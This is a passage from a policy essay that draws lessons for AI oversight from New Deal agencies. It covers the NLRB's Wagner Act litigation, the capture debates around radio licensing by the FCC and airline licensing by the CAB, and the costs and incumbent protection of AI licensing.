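The June order doesn't need a rule for what happens if the tester fails to decide in time, because its 30 days of early access are voluntary and lead to no decision. A compulsory scheme would need such a rule. If models were approved automatically at the deadline, as new drugs were under the 1938 law, a shortage of testers would put unexamined models on the market. If developers instead had to wait for explicit approval, the same shortage would delay all of them, and a government could slow the industry by underfunding the tester.

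A strict default also puts officials under pressure to lower the standard. Officials certified the 2,000 weak banks because the banks could not otherwise be insured. An AI regulator could face the same temptation if a popular model were awaiting approval with its tests half finished. It would have less excuse for giving in, though. Publishing a model's faults might help some attackers, but it would not ruin the developer the way a rumour can ruin a bank. Jones also knew that money would repair a bank, whereas AI developers do not yet know how to remove some faults, however much they spend.

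One way to choose, inferred from these cases, is to ask whether the developer can recall the model. Officials recovered about 98 percent of the elixir, but the rest killed 105 people. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can shut it off, as Anthropic had to do with Mythos and Fable in the summer of 2026. The 1938 rule might be good enough for such models, with a short deadline that the tester can extend after giving reasons. Nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded, so a developer who wanted to publish a very capable one would need explicit approval first.

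This division has its own problems. A hosted model can do permanent damage in an afternoon, for example by helping someone steal medical records. The division would also place the greatest burden on developers who publish their models, some of whom are small or foreign. Strict entry requirements can protect established companies, and critics made the same charge against licences for broadcasters and airlines.

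A regulator needs a way to act when a product turns out to be dangerous after release. Under the 1938 Act, the secretary had to offer a hearing before suspending a drug. The 1962 law allows immediate suspension if there is an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary or acting secretary must make that decision personally, and the company gets prompt notice and a fast hearing. This procedure is much clearer than the one that took Anthropic's models offline.

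The default would matter less if CAISI had more testers. It would have far fewer models to examine than the FDIC had banks, but it has no equivalent of the state banking departments to borrow staff from. It could ask for staff from the national laboratories, the intelligence agencies and the British institute. Developers have many more people with the right skills, but recruiting from the industry, as the FDIC did, would be riskier for CAISI. So few companies build these models that an engineer recruited from one would often be testing a former employer or its direct rival.

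### Tests and fees

Bank examiners in 1933 agreed on what solvency meant, but not always on how to measure it. When bond prices fall, a bank looks weaker if the examiner values its bonds at market price instead of the value in the bank's books. In 1938, after complaints that harsh examinations were making a recession worse, federal regulators agreed to use book value for most bonds. The change raised the average bank's capital ratio only from 12.6 to 12.8 percent, but it could determine whether a weak bank survived.

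Drug reviewers had a looser standard, because the 1938 Act required only "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". Smith explains that the right test depended on how the drug would be used. A drug for arthritis, which patients might take for years, needed long animal studies, while an anaesthetic for a single operation did not. The FDA would accept a dangerous drug if it could save lives and nothing safer worked. Its reviewers and the companies worked out what counted as an adequate investigation over many applications.

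That is encouraging for AI, where testers can measure some abilities but have not agreed on a passing score. The FDA now settles many such questions by agreeing with the company in advance on "end points", the results that will count as success. For a cancer drug, a smaller tumour can serve as an early sign that the drug works. An AI regulator could do the same for a narrow danger, such as how much a model helps an untrained person make a pathogen. Overall safety is harder to judge, because the FDA weighs a drug's harm against its benefit for a particular illness, and a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its harm against.

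In the meantime, a regulator could start as the FDIC did, with one modest requirement for everyone and a harder examination a few months later. The first requirement might be that a developer run a fixed list of tests and submit the complete results. Customers might mistake a pass for a guarantee of safety. The FDIC's early passes did come with a guarantee, because it repaid depositors up to the insured limit even if the examiner had been wrong.

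The AI Now Institute treats the FDA's funding as a warning. It cites a 2022 estimate that company fees fund 65 percent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back to companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. It also meets with the industry far more often than with the public. This gives reviewers a stronger reason to finish on time than to keep asking questions.

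Bank assessments also come from the regulated industry, but in 1935 Congress fixed the rate by law, so a bank that disliked its examiner could not pay less. That suggests industry funding is dangerous mainly when companies can bargain over how much they pay. Bankers still complained that the rate was too high, and in 1950 Congress began returning part of the money to them each year. AI developers would lobby against a levy in the same way, but if Congress set it by a fixed formula, they would at least have to argue in public, and not with the people running the tests. As with the FDIC, the government would have to pay for the first examinations itself, because testers must be at work before the levy brings in much money.

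## The National Labor Relations Board: two weak boards, then one designed for the courts

Employers in the 1930s needed nothing from a labour board, unlike banks that wanted deposit insurance or companies with a new drug. Many employers refused to deal with one. The boards that the government set up in 1933 and 1934 could investigate and mediate disputes but could not make employers obey. In 1935 Congress created a stronger National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which could ask a federal court to enforce its orders. The new board then waited almost two years to learn whether the Supreme Court would uphold the law.

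### The boards of 1933 and 1934

Section 7(a) of the National Industrial Recovery Act promised workers the right to organise and to bargain through representatives they chose. Many employers would not recognise the unions their workers joined, and strikes spread in the summer of 1933. In August Roosevelt created the National Labor Board to settle them. Senator Robert Wagner of New York chaired the board, which also had three members from industry and three from labour.

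According to the NLRB's own history, this board settled 1,019 strikes and averted 498 more before its authority ran out in June 1934. But the only penalty for refusing to bargain was that the NRA could take away an employer's Blue Eagle, and it did so to just four employers for violating section 7(a). Spartacus Educational's *National Labor Relations Act* quotes a memoir by Rexford Tugwell, one of Roosevelt's advisers, that names Ford, Weirton Steel and Budd Manufacturing among the companies that held out. Some refused to comply, and others avoided real bargaining by using company unions, which management controlled.

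In June 1934 Congress authorised a replacement, also called the National Labor Relations Board, whose three members represented the public instead of industry and labour. Rodriguez and Weingast (2021) explain in *Engineering the Modern Administrative State* that this board, like its predecessor, depended on the NRA and the Justice Department for enforcement, and both had other priorities. Roosevelt also intervened in disputes as he saw fit. Employers had good reason to delay, since nobody knew whether the law was constitutional.

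The 1934 board lost its legal basis when the Supreme Court decided *Schechter* in May 1935. But its decisions had begun to define what fair bargaining required, and the next board could build on them.

### What the Wagner Act changed

Wagner began redrafting his labour bill in the autumn of 1934 to solve the enforcement problem, according to the NLRB's *1935 passage of the Wagner Act*. Roosevelt signed the bill on 5 July 1935 as the National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act. It listed "unfair labor practices" that employers could not commit, such as firing someone for joining a union. It also put the new Board in charge of elections in which workers chose a union.

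If a steel mill fired a worker who had just joined a union, the worker or the union could file a charge with one of the Board's regional offices. If the charge looked sound, the Board issued a complaint and held a hearing, and it could subpoena the mill's records. If the Board found that the mill had broken the law, it could order the mill to rehire the worker with back pay. The mill could ignore that order until a federal court of appeals approved it. But the court had to accept the Board's findings of fact if evidence supported them, so the mill could not get a new trial on why it had fired the worker.

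That protection mattered because courts had often redone agencies' work. Schiller (2007), in *The Era of Deference*, describes a Pennsylvania water company that paid $3,900 for nine acres on an island in the Ohio River and later valued the land at $100,000 or more, which would have let it charge customers higher rates. The company said a sandbar there purified the river water. The state's utility commission found, with help from the state geologist, that the water came from an aquifer the company could have reached at many other places. In 1920 the US Supreme Court held that a court must use independent judgment on both the facts and the law in such a case. By 1932 the Court deferred more to agencies, and it let an official's factual findings stand in disputes over injured dock workers' compensation if evidence supported them.

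The Wagner Act's procedure closely followed that of the Federal Trade Commission, which had issued complaints, held hearings and gone to the appeals courts since 1914. This model was a fortunate choice, because in *Schechter* the justices contrasted the NRA's lack of procedure with the FTC's procedures. Wagner's bill had been before the Senate for three months when the Court ruled, and Rodriguez and Weingast find that its drafters had anticipated most of what the Court wanted.

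### Choosing the cases

Employers decided that the Act was invalid without waiting for a ruling. In September 1935 the American Liberty League, a conservative group opposed to the New Deal, published a long legal brief advising them to disregard the Act. Federal courts issued nearly 100 injunctions against its operation, and the NLRB's *1937 Act Held Constitutional* describes the Board as effectively paralysed until the Supreme Court ruled.

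Government lawyers had started planning for that ruling four days after Roosevelt signed the Act. Gross (1970), in *Economics, Politics, and the Law*, reconstructs the plan from the Board's files. The lawyers were fairly confident that Congress could protect workers' right to organise, because the Court had upheld similar protection for railway workers in 1930. They worried more about whether a dispute inside a factory counted as interstate commerce.

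The Act gave two reasons why labour relations affected interstate commerce: low wages reduced workers' spending and so hurt trade everywhere, and unfair treatment caused strikes, which physically stopped goods from moving. The Board relied on the second because the Court had rejected reasoning like the first in *Schechter*. The Board also argued from the facts of each company, because a general argument might have seemed to put all American labour relations under federal control. A specific argument would let cautious justices rule for the Board without going that far.

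A memorandum of July 1935 ranked industries by how safe they were as test cases. Transport and communications came first, because their employees worked directly in interstate commerce. Businesses that the Court had already placed in the flow of commerce, such as stockyards and grain elevators, came next. Manufacturing was "generally less desirable", but the Board could not avoid it for long because most of its potential cases were there.

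But employers could choose cases too. Any company that received an order from the Board could challenge it in an appeals court, and the case might then reach the Supreme Court even if the Board didn't want it to. J. Warren Madden, the Board's chairman, wanted to avoid "sick chicken" cases, a reference to the Schechters' slaughterhouse. For several months the regional offices needed Washington's approval before issuing any complaint. Regional directors also persuaded union officials to withdraw weak charges by warning them that losing the wrong case could destroy the whole project. As a result, some workers with valid complaints got no help, and the Board admitted in its 1936 instructions that it would become harder to keep labour's confidence.

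The Board brought five cases, against a bus line, the Associated Press, a steel company, a trailer maker and a clothing manufacturer. It lost all three manufacturing cases in the appeals courts. This helped the Board because the losing side decides whether to ask the Supreme Court for review, so it could hold those cases back until the stronger bus line and Associated Press cases were ready to go with them.

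### The evidence in *Jones & Laughlin*

The main manufacturing case concerned Jones & Laughlin, a large steel company accused of firing union members at its plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The Board's lawyers had hoped for an employer whose unfair practices had caused a strike that shut its plant, but production at Jones & Laughlin had never stopped. The Board therefore had to show that such practices were likely to cause a serious strike in the steel industry.

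This work required economists. The Board had hired David Saposs, a labour economist, although Madden told him at their first meeting that he hadn't "the slightest idea" what Saposs could do there. Saposs's Division of Economic Research helped assemble a history of American strikes, including the 1919 steel strike, and traced how Jones & Laughlin moved raw materials and finished steel across state lines. Labour experts testified on these subjects for several days in April 1936. The company called the material "a miscellany of economic and political opinions" and objected that the Board was blaming it for other companies' behaviour. It said that guesswork could not connect the firing of thirteen men with interstate commerce.

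The Supreme Court upheld the Act on 12 April 1937 in *National Labor Relations Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp*. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes refused to "shut our eyes to the plainest facts of our national life". His opinion cited the 1919 strike and several of the government reports that Saposs's division had supplied. The Board won the other four cases on the same day. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wagner Act Cases*, all the justices agreed that the bus line and the Associated Press were in interstate commerce, but split five to four on each of the manufacturers.

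### Design or a change in the Court

The same nine justices had decided *Schechter* in 1935 and *Carter Coal* in 1936. Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts had voted against the coal law's labour rules, and less than a year later they voted for the Board. In between, Roosevelt had won re-election by a landslide. On 5 February 1937, three days before the Court began hearing the labour cases, he announced a plan to appoint up to six more justices, one for each sitting justice over 70. Meanwhile, violent strikes and factory occupations were spreading in the steel and car industries.

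Rodriguez and Weingast argue that the usual story, in which the Court upheld the law out of fear, gives the law's drafters too little credit. Hughes's opinion listed features that the NRA's codes had lacked, such as notice, a hearing, findings based on evidence, and review by a court. On this reading, Congress had followed the justices' 1935 guidance on how to write an acceptable law.

Gross is more sceptical about the Board's strategy. The government had already proved in *Carter Coal* that coal strikes interfered with trade across the country, but still lost. He gives more credit to the election, the threat to the Court and the strikes.

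Each explanation fits a different part of the decision. Careful drafting probably settled the objections about procedure and delegation, on which the NRA had lost unanimously, but it is less likely to have settled the question of interstate commerce. The Board beat a medium-sized clothing maker by the same five to four vote as a giant steel company, although a strike at the clothing maker would have done much less damage to national trade. This suggests that two justices had changed their view of manufacturing in general. The Board's strategy still mattered, because it kept a weaker case from reaching the Court first and gave Hughes a record to base his opinion on. The SEC had benefited from a similar delay.

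### The Smith Committee

The Board's caseload rose by 1,000 percent after the ruling, according to the NLRB's *1935 Enforcement of the Wagner Act*, and Congress gave it money for more staff. Courts were also becoming more willing to defer to agencies, though not everywhere. Feeney-Gallagher's *Battle on the Benches* compares one federal appeals court that welcomed the Board's aggressive enforcement with another that was hostile to its powers.

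Many employers accused the Board of favouring labour. The American Federation of Labor, the older of the country's two rival union federations, was also hostile. The Board decided which workers would vote together in a union election, and that choice could determine which federation won.

In 1939 the House of Representatives set up a special committee under Howard Smith, a conservative Democrat from Virginia, to investigate the Board. The committee's main legal complaint concerned Inland Steel, which had refused to sign a written contract with a union. The Board had asked Saposs to prepare evidence on whether written contracts were a normal part of bargaining, and then relied on it in ruling against the company. The committee noted that an appeals court had already called the Board "prosecutor, judge, jury, and executioner", and added that it was now its own witness too.

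Gross thinks this was a poor example of unfairness. Saposs had given his evidence openly at the hearing, and Inland Steel had answered it with its own expert, a University of Chicago professor who also submitted a long written reply. The company would have been much worse off if the Board had consulted Saposs privately.

The committee spent more effort on Saposs himself. It portrayed him as a Communist, citing selected passages from his writings, his birth in Russia and his membership in a student socialist club. Gross calls him one of the most committed anti-Communists at the Board. The committee's two New Deal Democrats defended his division but would not defend him. He also had few allies among the Board's lawyers, because he had argued with them for years over how much economics their cases needed.

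Congress abolished the division in October 1940, and in 1947 it barred the Board from hiring anyone for "economic analysis". The Board could no longer study how well its decisions worked. Writing in 1970, Gross found that nobody had thoroughly examined whether the Board's basic remedy, ordering employers to rehire workers, was effective. The ban also left the Board more dependent on information from the companies and unions that appeared before it.

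### The split of 1947

The same 1947 law, usually called the Taft-Hartley Act, separated the Board's prosecutors from its judges. It gave the general counsel "final authority" to investigate charges and issue complaints, while the Board members kept the power to decide cases. Ten years earlier, the Brownlow Committee had wanted a similar separation for all the independent commissions.

The arrangement addresses the objection that officials who accuse a company will also want to convict it. But it gives the general counsel great power over what the Board can do, because the Board members never hear a case, however strong, if the general counsel declines to issue a complaint. This is why Landis doubted that separate judges would help much.

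The split also hasn't ended the legal attacks. Amazon and SpaceX are among the companies now arguing in court that the Board's in-house process is unconstitutional (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*).

### A board that could not decide

The modern Board has five seats and needs a quorum of three to decide a case. In January 2025 President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member with more than three years left in her term, which left the Board with two members. The Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum, the NLRB is starting to roll...* says he fired her for decisions that "unduly disfavored" employers. The institute, a labour-leaning think tank, counts 345 days without a quorum.

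A judge briefly reinstated Wilcox in March, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold and reversed it in December. An acting general counsel kept the Board's daily enforcement work going. But as Honigman's *The National Labor Relations Board Regains a Quorum and Resumes Operations* explains, the Board itself could not settle disputed elections or decide unfair-practice cases. Hundreds of cases waited, and an employer that expected to lose had a strong reason to appeal because the Board could not rule.

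The Board regained its quorum on 7 January 2026, when two Trump appointees, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, took office. Murphy had worked at the Board for 47 years, and Mayer had been Boeing's chief labour lawyer. According to Frantz Ward's *What Can Employers Expect From the New NLRB Quorum?*, the Board issued its first decision since March 2025 on 15 January. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, and gave the only Democrat a second term. By tradition the Board overrules precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans now have.

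In October the Supreme Court declined to hear Wilcox's appeal (Kruzel 2026, *US Supreme Court will not review Trump's firing of labor board member*). After *Slaughter*, a president who dislikes the Board's decisions can stop it from deciding anything by removing members and leaving their seats empty. The Wagner Act's drafters had protected the Board from hostile courts, but its protection from a hostile president depended on a rule the Court has now abandoned.

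### What this suggests for AI regulators

The historians of the Board do not write about AI, so these lessons are inferences. Like the boards of 1933 and 1934, CAISI can do useful work with companies that cooperate but cannot compel one that refuses. The 1,019 settled strikes are a good reason to keep a voluntary body running while Congress debates a stronger one. But the companies that refuse may be the ones a regulator most needs to examine, as Ford and Weirton Steel were. The 1934 board also left decisions for its successor to use. CAISI's tests could similarly help a future regulator, but only if CAISI keeps full records and can publish more of them than the administration now allows.

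The Wagner Act also suggests a middle course between letting officials block a model on their own authority and making them prove everything to a judge, as Anthropic's leaked bill would have done. The regulator would hold the hearing and find the facts, and a court would check the law and whether evidence supported the findings. The drawback is delay. The union filed its charge against Jones & Laughlin in January 1936, and the Supreme Court ruled 15 months later. In that time, a developer might replace a disputed AI model several times. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to hold back a dangerous model briefly while a court quickly reviewed the order.

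An AI regulator would also have less choice of test cases. The Board could wait for a suitable employer because workers all over the country were filing charges. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so the first to resist an order may determine which case the courts hear. SpaceX, which signed the September accord on AI safety, has already challenged the NLRB's basic structure in court.

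An AI regulator that tests models and then rules on them would face the Smith Committee's complaint about an agency acting as its own witness. Separating the testers from the officials who decide would help, and so would the procedure in *Inland Steel*, where the company saw the evidence and answered it with its own expert. The regulator would have to keep some details of a biological or hacking test from the public, but it could usually show them to the developer. The law should also specify who may act if the deciding panel loses its quorum. Otherwise a few empty seats could block every new model or let every one through, depending on the law's default.

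## Broadcasting and airlines: two licensing agencies and the charge of capture

Unlike the employers that the NLRB regulated, radio stations and airlines needed a licence to operate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed radio stations, and the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) licensed airlines. These licences could be very valuable, and critics have long accused both agencies of serving the companies that already held them. Opponents of AI licensing similarly object that it would protect today's leading developers from newcomers.

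### How radio licences became political favours

The FCC began as the Federal Radio Commission, which Congress set up in 1927. Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department assigned frequencies until 1926, when a federal court and the attorney general found that it had no authority to do so. New stations quickly appeared, and rich ones raised their transmitting power and interfered with their neighbours' signals. The new commission had 96 channels for 733 stations. It was to grant licences as "public convenience, interest, or necessity" required, but this standard gave little guidance for choosing between two stations that wanted the same channel. In 1934 Congress added telephones and telegraphs to the commission's work and renamed it the FCC.

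In *The Shallow State*, Ernst (2019) describes how politicians, the broadcasting networks, and a small circle of radio lawyers pushed the agency around for most of the 1930s.

Politicians realised that a station owner could repay them for a licence with campaign contributions and friendly news coverage. The commission kept licences short, at first three months, so that it could remove surplus stations by not renewing them. This also gave every owner a reason to stay on good terms with a congressman. One senator asked James Watson of Indiana whether his appearance at a renewal hearing would carry more weight than an ordinary citizen's. Watson replied, "If it would not, I have lived in vain." Roosevelt needed votes in Congress and chose commissioners to please its members. The FCC's first chairman, Eugene Sykes, had not owned a radio when he joined its predecessor.

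The two big networks, NBC and CBS, gained from the way the FCC chose between applicants. Critics said that it usually preferred the applicant with stronger finances. This preference tended to favour network affiliates, because banks lent more readily to stations with a network contract. The two companies' share of stations rose from about 6 percent in 1927 to 41 percent in 1940. In 1938 the 327 stations affiliated with a network made $9.7 million, while the 310 independent stations together lost $150,000.

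Nobody proved that the networks bribed the FCC. In 1935 the FCC chairman's son, listening from a hotel closet, overheard drunken men in the next room say that a CBS vice-president controlled Sykes and could buy the whole commission for $25,000. Neither the FBI nor the FCC's own inquiry found anything to support the story. The networks may not have needed bribes, since a preference for well-financed stations already worked in their favour.

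Lawyers profited from the FCC's vagueness. Louis Caldwell, the radio commission's first general counsel and later the leading radio lawyer, complained that the FCC would recite a list of facts and grant one licence, then refuse another in the same week after reciting equivalent facts. A lawyer could learn what the commissioners wanted only by talking to insiders. Of the 101 lawyers who appeared before the radio commission in the early 1930s, 75 had offices in Washington. By 1936, seven of the nine men who had held the radio commission's top legal posts were practising before the FCC. One had represented CBS the month after he was general counsel.

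### The two-year ban

In early 1935 Senator Burton Wheeler attacked this traffic at a confirmation hearing, and the FCC quickly barred its lawyers from practising before it for two years after they left. Felix Frankfurter, still at Harvard, urged Landis to consider a similar rule at the SEC, according to History News Network's *The Revolving Door at the SEC*. The SEC barred former staff only from pending cases they knew about from working there. Landis answered that he needed good recruits, and that some of the FCC's lawyers made him shudder. Frankfurter replied that the FCC had hired its bad lawyers before it made the rule.

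The FCC also had to recruit most of its lawyers through the civil service, which tested them on general legal subjects and gave veterans extra points. Disabled veterans who passed went to the top of the list. In 1935 the candidate with the best score for a junior post, 99.75 out of 100, ranked thirty-seventh, and the general counsel could normally choose only among the top three names. Because the FCC faced both obstacles at once, it is hard to say how much harm the two-year ban did by itself. The FCC dropped the ban in November 1938.

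### Fly and the network rules

Frank McNinch, who became chairman in 1937, tried to clean up the agency by changing its procedures. He persuaded the commissioners to record the name of everyone who contacted them about a licence and to ignore any message outside the hearing record, but congressmen kept calling. He also fired the general counsel. But McNinch was often ill, and his colleagues quarrelled in public. His commission spent 73 days hearing 96 witnesses on the networks' monopoly power but issued no rules.

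James Lawrence Fly replaced Frank McNinch as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission on 1 September 1939. Fly had been general counsel of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government's regional power and development agency, and he wanted lawyers of the kind other New Deal agencies had. He got around the civil service lists by making one recruit his personal secretary and hiring others on temporary terms. The new staff came mostly from Harvard, Columbia and Yale. A new unit checked the factual claims that radio lawyers made. Fly also lengthened licences to a year and stopped holding hearings on routine renewals, which freed his staff to work on the networks.

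CBS's standard contract barred affiliates from carrying other networks' programmes and let CBS claim more of their airtime at four weeks' notice. NBC had adopted a similar contract, and together the two companies controlled about 87 percent of night-time broadcasting. In May 1941 the FCC ordered NBC to sell one of its two networks, shortened the contracts, and limited the hours a network could claim. It later softened the limit on hours, but the networks sued anyway.

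The Supreme Court upheld the rules in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* in 1943. Frankfurter, by then a justice, wrote that the FCC could consider who used the airwaves and how, as well as prevent interference between stations. The Court also found the public-interest standard definite enough to guide the agency. NBC sold its second network that year, and the buyer turned it into ABC.

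Ernst credits Fly's lawyers with turning the agency around, and the contrast with McNinch supports that view. But Fly had other advantages. Mutual, a smaller competitor of NBC and CBS, joined the FCC in fighting them. Wheeler, who chaired the Senate committee on interstate commerce, had pressed for the report on the networks. And much of the praise for Fly's staff comes from interviews its members gave years later.

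The FCC's improvement did not last either. A 1951 law review article blamed weak enforcement by Fly's successors for the rules' small effect on radio. Paul Porter, who followed Fly as chairman and later practised radio law, said that in the 1950s lawyers "arranged" FCC cases instead of trying them. Good staff made the FCC effective for about five years, but could not keep it effective after the next set of appointments.

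An able legal staff can also worry people who fear a president will misuse it. Roosevelt, who thought most newspaper publishers opposed him, privately pressed Fly to stop them from owning radio stations. Fly held long hearings and put off a decision, and in 1944 the FCC announced that it would not adopt a rule against such ownership.

### Forty years without a new trunk airline

The FCC had to ration licences because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place. Airlines had no such natural limit in 1938, apart from crowding at a few airports. But the airlines' trade association warned Congress that cut-throat competition would ruin the industry and lobbied for a law to control entry.

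The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) gave it that law. A new airline had to show that it was fit to fly and that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. The second requirement let established airlines argue that a route already had enough flights. Airlines already flying before the Act could claim certificates for their existing routes under a "grandfather" clause, and these certificates had no expiry date. Wikipedia's *Trunk carrier* dates most of the certificates of the major, or "trunk", airlines to 1939–1941.

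According to Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, the agency controlled new routes, route closures, fares, subsidies and mergers. It decided small matters one by one. The *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940) reported that in March 1940 officials let Northwest Airlines fly between the Twin Cities and Duluth but refused permission for other routes in the region. They also refused Condor Air Lines a grandfather certificate for its route from Alameda to Monterey, California. Later that year the work passed to the newly named CAB.

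Sixteen trunk airlines received certificates under the grandfather clause. By 1974, mergers had reduced the domestic trunk airlines to ten. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy found that between 1950 and 1974 the CAB received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and granted none. The CAB did admit smaller airlines to serve small towns after the Second World War, but it never let a new company compete with the trunk airlines as an equal.

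The subcommittee could estimate what this cost passengers because the CAB did not regulate flights within a single state. In 1974 Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California, charged about $19 for the 338 miles between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The regulated fare between Chicago and Minneapolis, almost the same distance, was about twice that. Part of the gap could be explained by California's good flying weather and the route's traffic, among the heaviest in the world, as defenders of the CAB pointed out. But low fares had helped to make the route busy, and Southwest Airlines offered similarly low fares within Texas.

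The trunk airlines did not keep all of this money. Since they could not compete by cutting fares, they offered better meals and more frequent flights. Their planes often flew about half empty, so high fares did not bring consistently high profits.

### How the airlines lost their protection

Economists had criticised the CAB for years, but Kennedy's hearings in 1974 and 1975 turned their complaints into a political issue. Stephen Breyer, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, ran the inquiry. President Gerald Ford then proposed a deregulation bill, and his appointee as CAB chairman, John Robson, began to relax the rules. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who wanted competition. Kahn's Board approved discount fares and opened routes, which let Congress see some of the results before it voted. Most trunk airlines opposed deregulation at first, but United,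 the largest, supported it.

Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978 (Keller, 2018, *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*). The CAB lost control of domestic routes in 1981 and of domestic fares at the start of 1983. It closed at the start of 1985.

Congress could close the CAB without endangering passengers because it had moved the board's safety rules to another agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, in 1958. Airlines still need safety certificates, but an airline that meets the standards no longer has to show that the public needs another airline.

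### Explanations of capture

The political scientist Marver Bernstein offered an early general theory of the life cycle of regulatory commissions in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). On his account, public anger leads to the creation of a commission, which begins with energy and a sense of mission. Then the public loses interest, the commission settles into routine, and in old age it mainly protects the industry it regulates. Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a client not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become friendlier to the railways as it aged.

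Neither the FCC nor the CAB fits this pattern well. The FCC and its predecessor were weakest in their first twelve years, improved under Fly and then declined. The CAB protected existing airlines from the beginning, but late in its existence it helped end its own powers. Appointments and political pressure explain these changes better than age does.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation from the start, and that it "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The CAB was one of his examples, and the airlines' lobbying in 1938 supports him. But his theory does not easily explain why Congress removed the airlines' protection in 1978, when most of the industry still defended it. Stigler also wanted scholars to infer a law's true purpose from its effects. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation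 helps somebody, so a scholar who looks for a winner will always find one.

Landis, who had run the CAB in 1946 and 1947, gave a less cynical explanation in his 1960 report to President-elect Kennedy. He wrote that the FCC had "drifted, vacillated and stalled in almost every major area", and he suspected that the networks had too much influence over it. But he did not think that most officials were corrupt. Industry representatives made their case to the agencies every day and consumers rarely did, so even honest officials came to see problems as the industry saw them. This account fits the FCC of the 1950s better than the CAB, because Congress had written the protection of existing airlines into the law.

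### Stricter proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars diagnose capture too easily. Olney's letter, for example, shows only what one railway lawyer expected to happen. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

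1. State what the public interest required, in a form that others can challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the change and did enough to cause a good part of it.

The first step is the hardest, because people disagree about what the public interest is. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests using the aims Congress wrote into law. That works badly for the CAB, whose statute required it to promote the airline industry as well as serve the public.

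An early radio case shows why the third step matters. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, although a wider band would have made room for more stations. Many economists took this as proof that existing broadcasters had captured the commission. *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics* warns that scholars can read a theory into the historical evidence they use to test it, and looks for evidence both for and against capture in this case. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the 2014 book, Moss and Carpenter report that a later study by Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of capture by broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers also opposed a wider band, partly because existing sets could not have received the new stations.

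| Test | Refusal to widen the radio band, 1927 | FCC licensing before Fly | CAB control of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the public lose? | Doubtful, since listeners supported the decision | Probably, because money and connections decided many cases | Yes, through higher fares and less choice |
| Did the industry gain? | Existing broadcasters did | Network affiliates did | Trunk airlines did, though they spent much of the gain |
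| Did the industry cause it? | No good evidence | Partly, along with politicians and radio lawyers | It lobbied for the 1938 Act, but its role in each refusal is harder to prove |

Carpenter and Moss say the CAB's control of entry probably comes closest to passing all three tests, but even there they find the proof of the industry's role incomplete. The early FCC is a mixed case, because politicians wanted favours for their own stations as well as for the networks.

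Moss and Carpenter also separate strong capture from weak capture. Suppose a regulation would bring benefits *B* at a cost *K* if nobody had captured it, and capture reduces its value by *C*. In a simplified version of their formula, the regulation is still worth having if

*B − K − C > 0*

If the result is positive, capture is weak, and the sensible response is to reduce *C*. If it is negative, capture is strong, and the public would be better off without the regulation or with a replacement. The CAB's control of routes and fares had small benefits by the 1970s, so it did not take much capture to make abolition the better choice. Safety certificates for aircraft have much larger benefits, so a few favours to manufacturers would not justify abolishing them.

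### Who would gain from an AI licence

These historians do not discuss AI licensing, so what follows is inference. The objection that licensing protects incumbents covers two rules, one on which developers need a licence and one on how hard it is to get.

A high licensing threshold mostly helps small developers, because it exempts them. The computing threshold in Thomas's "FINRA for AI" plan, for example, would burden the largest companies and exempt most others. But a fixed threshold risks catching smaller firms later, as computing gets cheaper.

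A demanding test is more likely to help incumbents. Suppose a licence costs $10 million in tests, staff and paperwork. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20 percent for one with $50 million. The large company may dislike the expense but still gain if the requirement keeps a rival out. Thomas's reply is that anyone able to train a frontier model can afford such costs. This is a good answer for well-funded newcomers, but a weaker one for a developer that cheaply adapts someone else's published model or cannot raise money until it has a licence.

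If licences prevented a serious attack with a biological weapon, *B* in the formula would be so large that the public could tolerate some protection of incumbents. But if licensing only produced paperwork, even mild protection could make it harmful. A regulator therefore needs to show that its tests find dangers that developers would otherwise miss or ignore.

### Evidence of company influence

Some AI companies have asked for licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. Critics called this an attempt to shut out rivals, but the request alone does not prove that motive. Congress did not pass a licensing requirement.

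There is more evidence of companies trying to weaken rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to classify general-purpose models as "high risk" by default, and that the later draft law did not classify them that way. In 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to amend SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before harm had occurred. The legislators made both changes in some form, but the governor vetoed the bill.

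The California case passes the second and third of Carpenter and Moss's tests fairly well, since Anthropic asked for changes in a public letter and the bill moved towards what the company wanted. The case may fail the first test, because some people with no stake in the company agreed with Anthropic that officials did not yet know enough to prescribe safety practices in detail. OpenAI opposed even the weaker bill.

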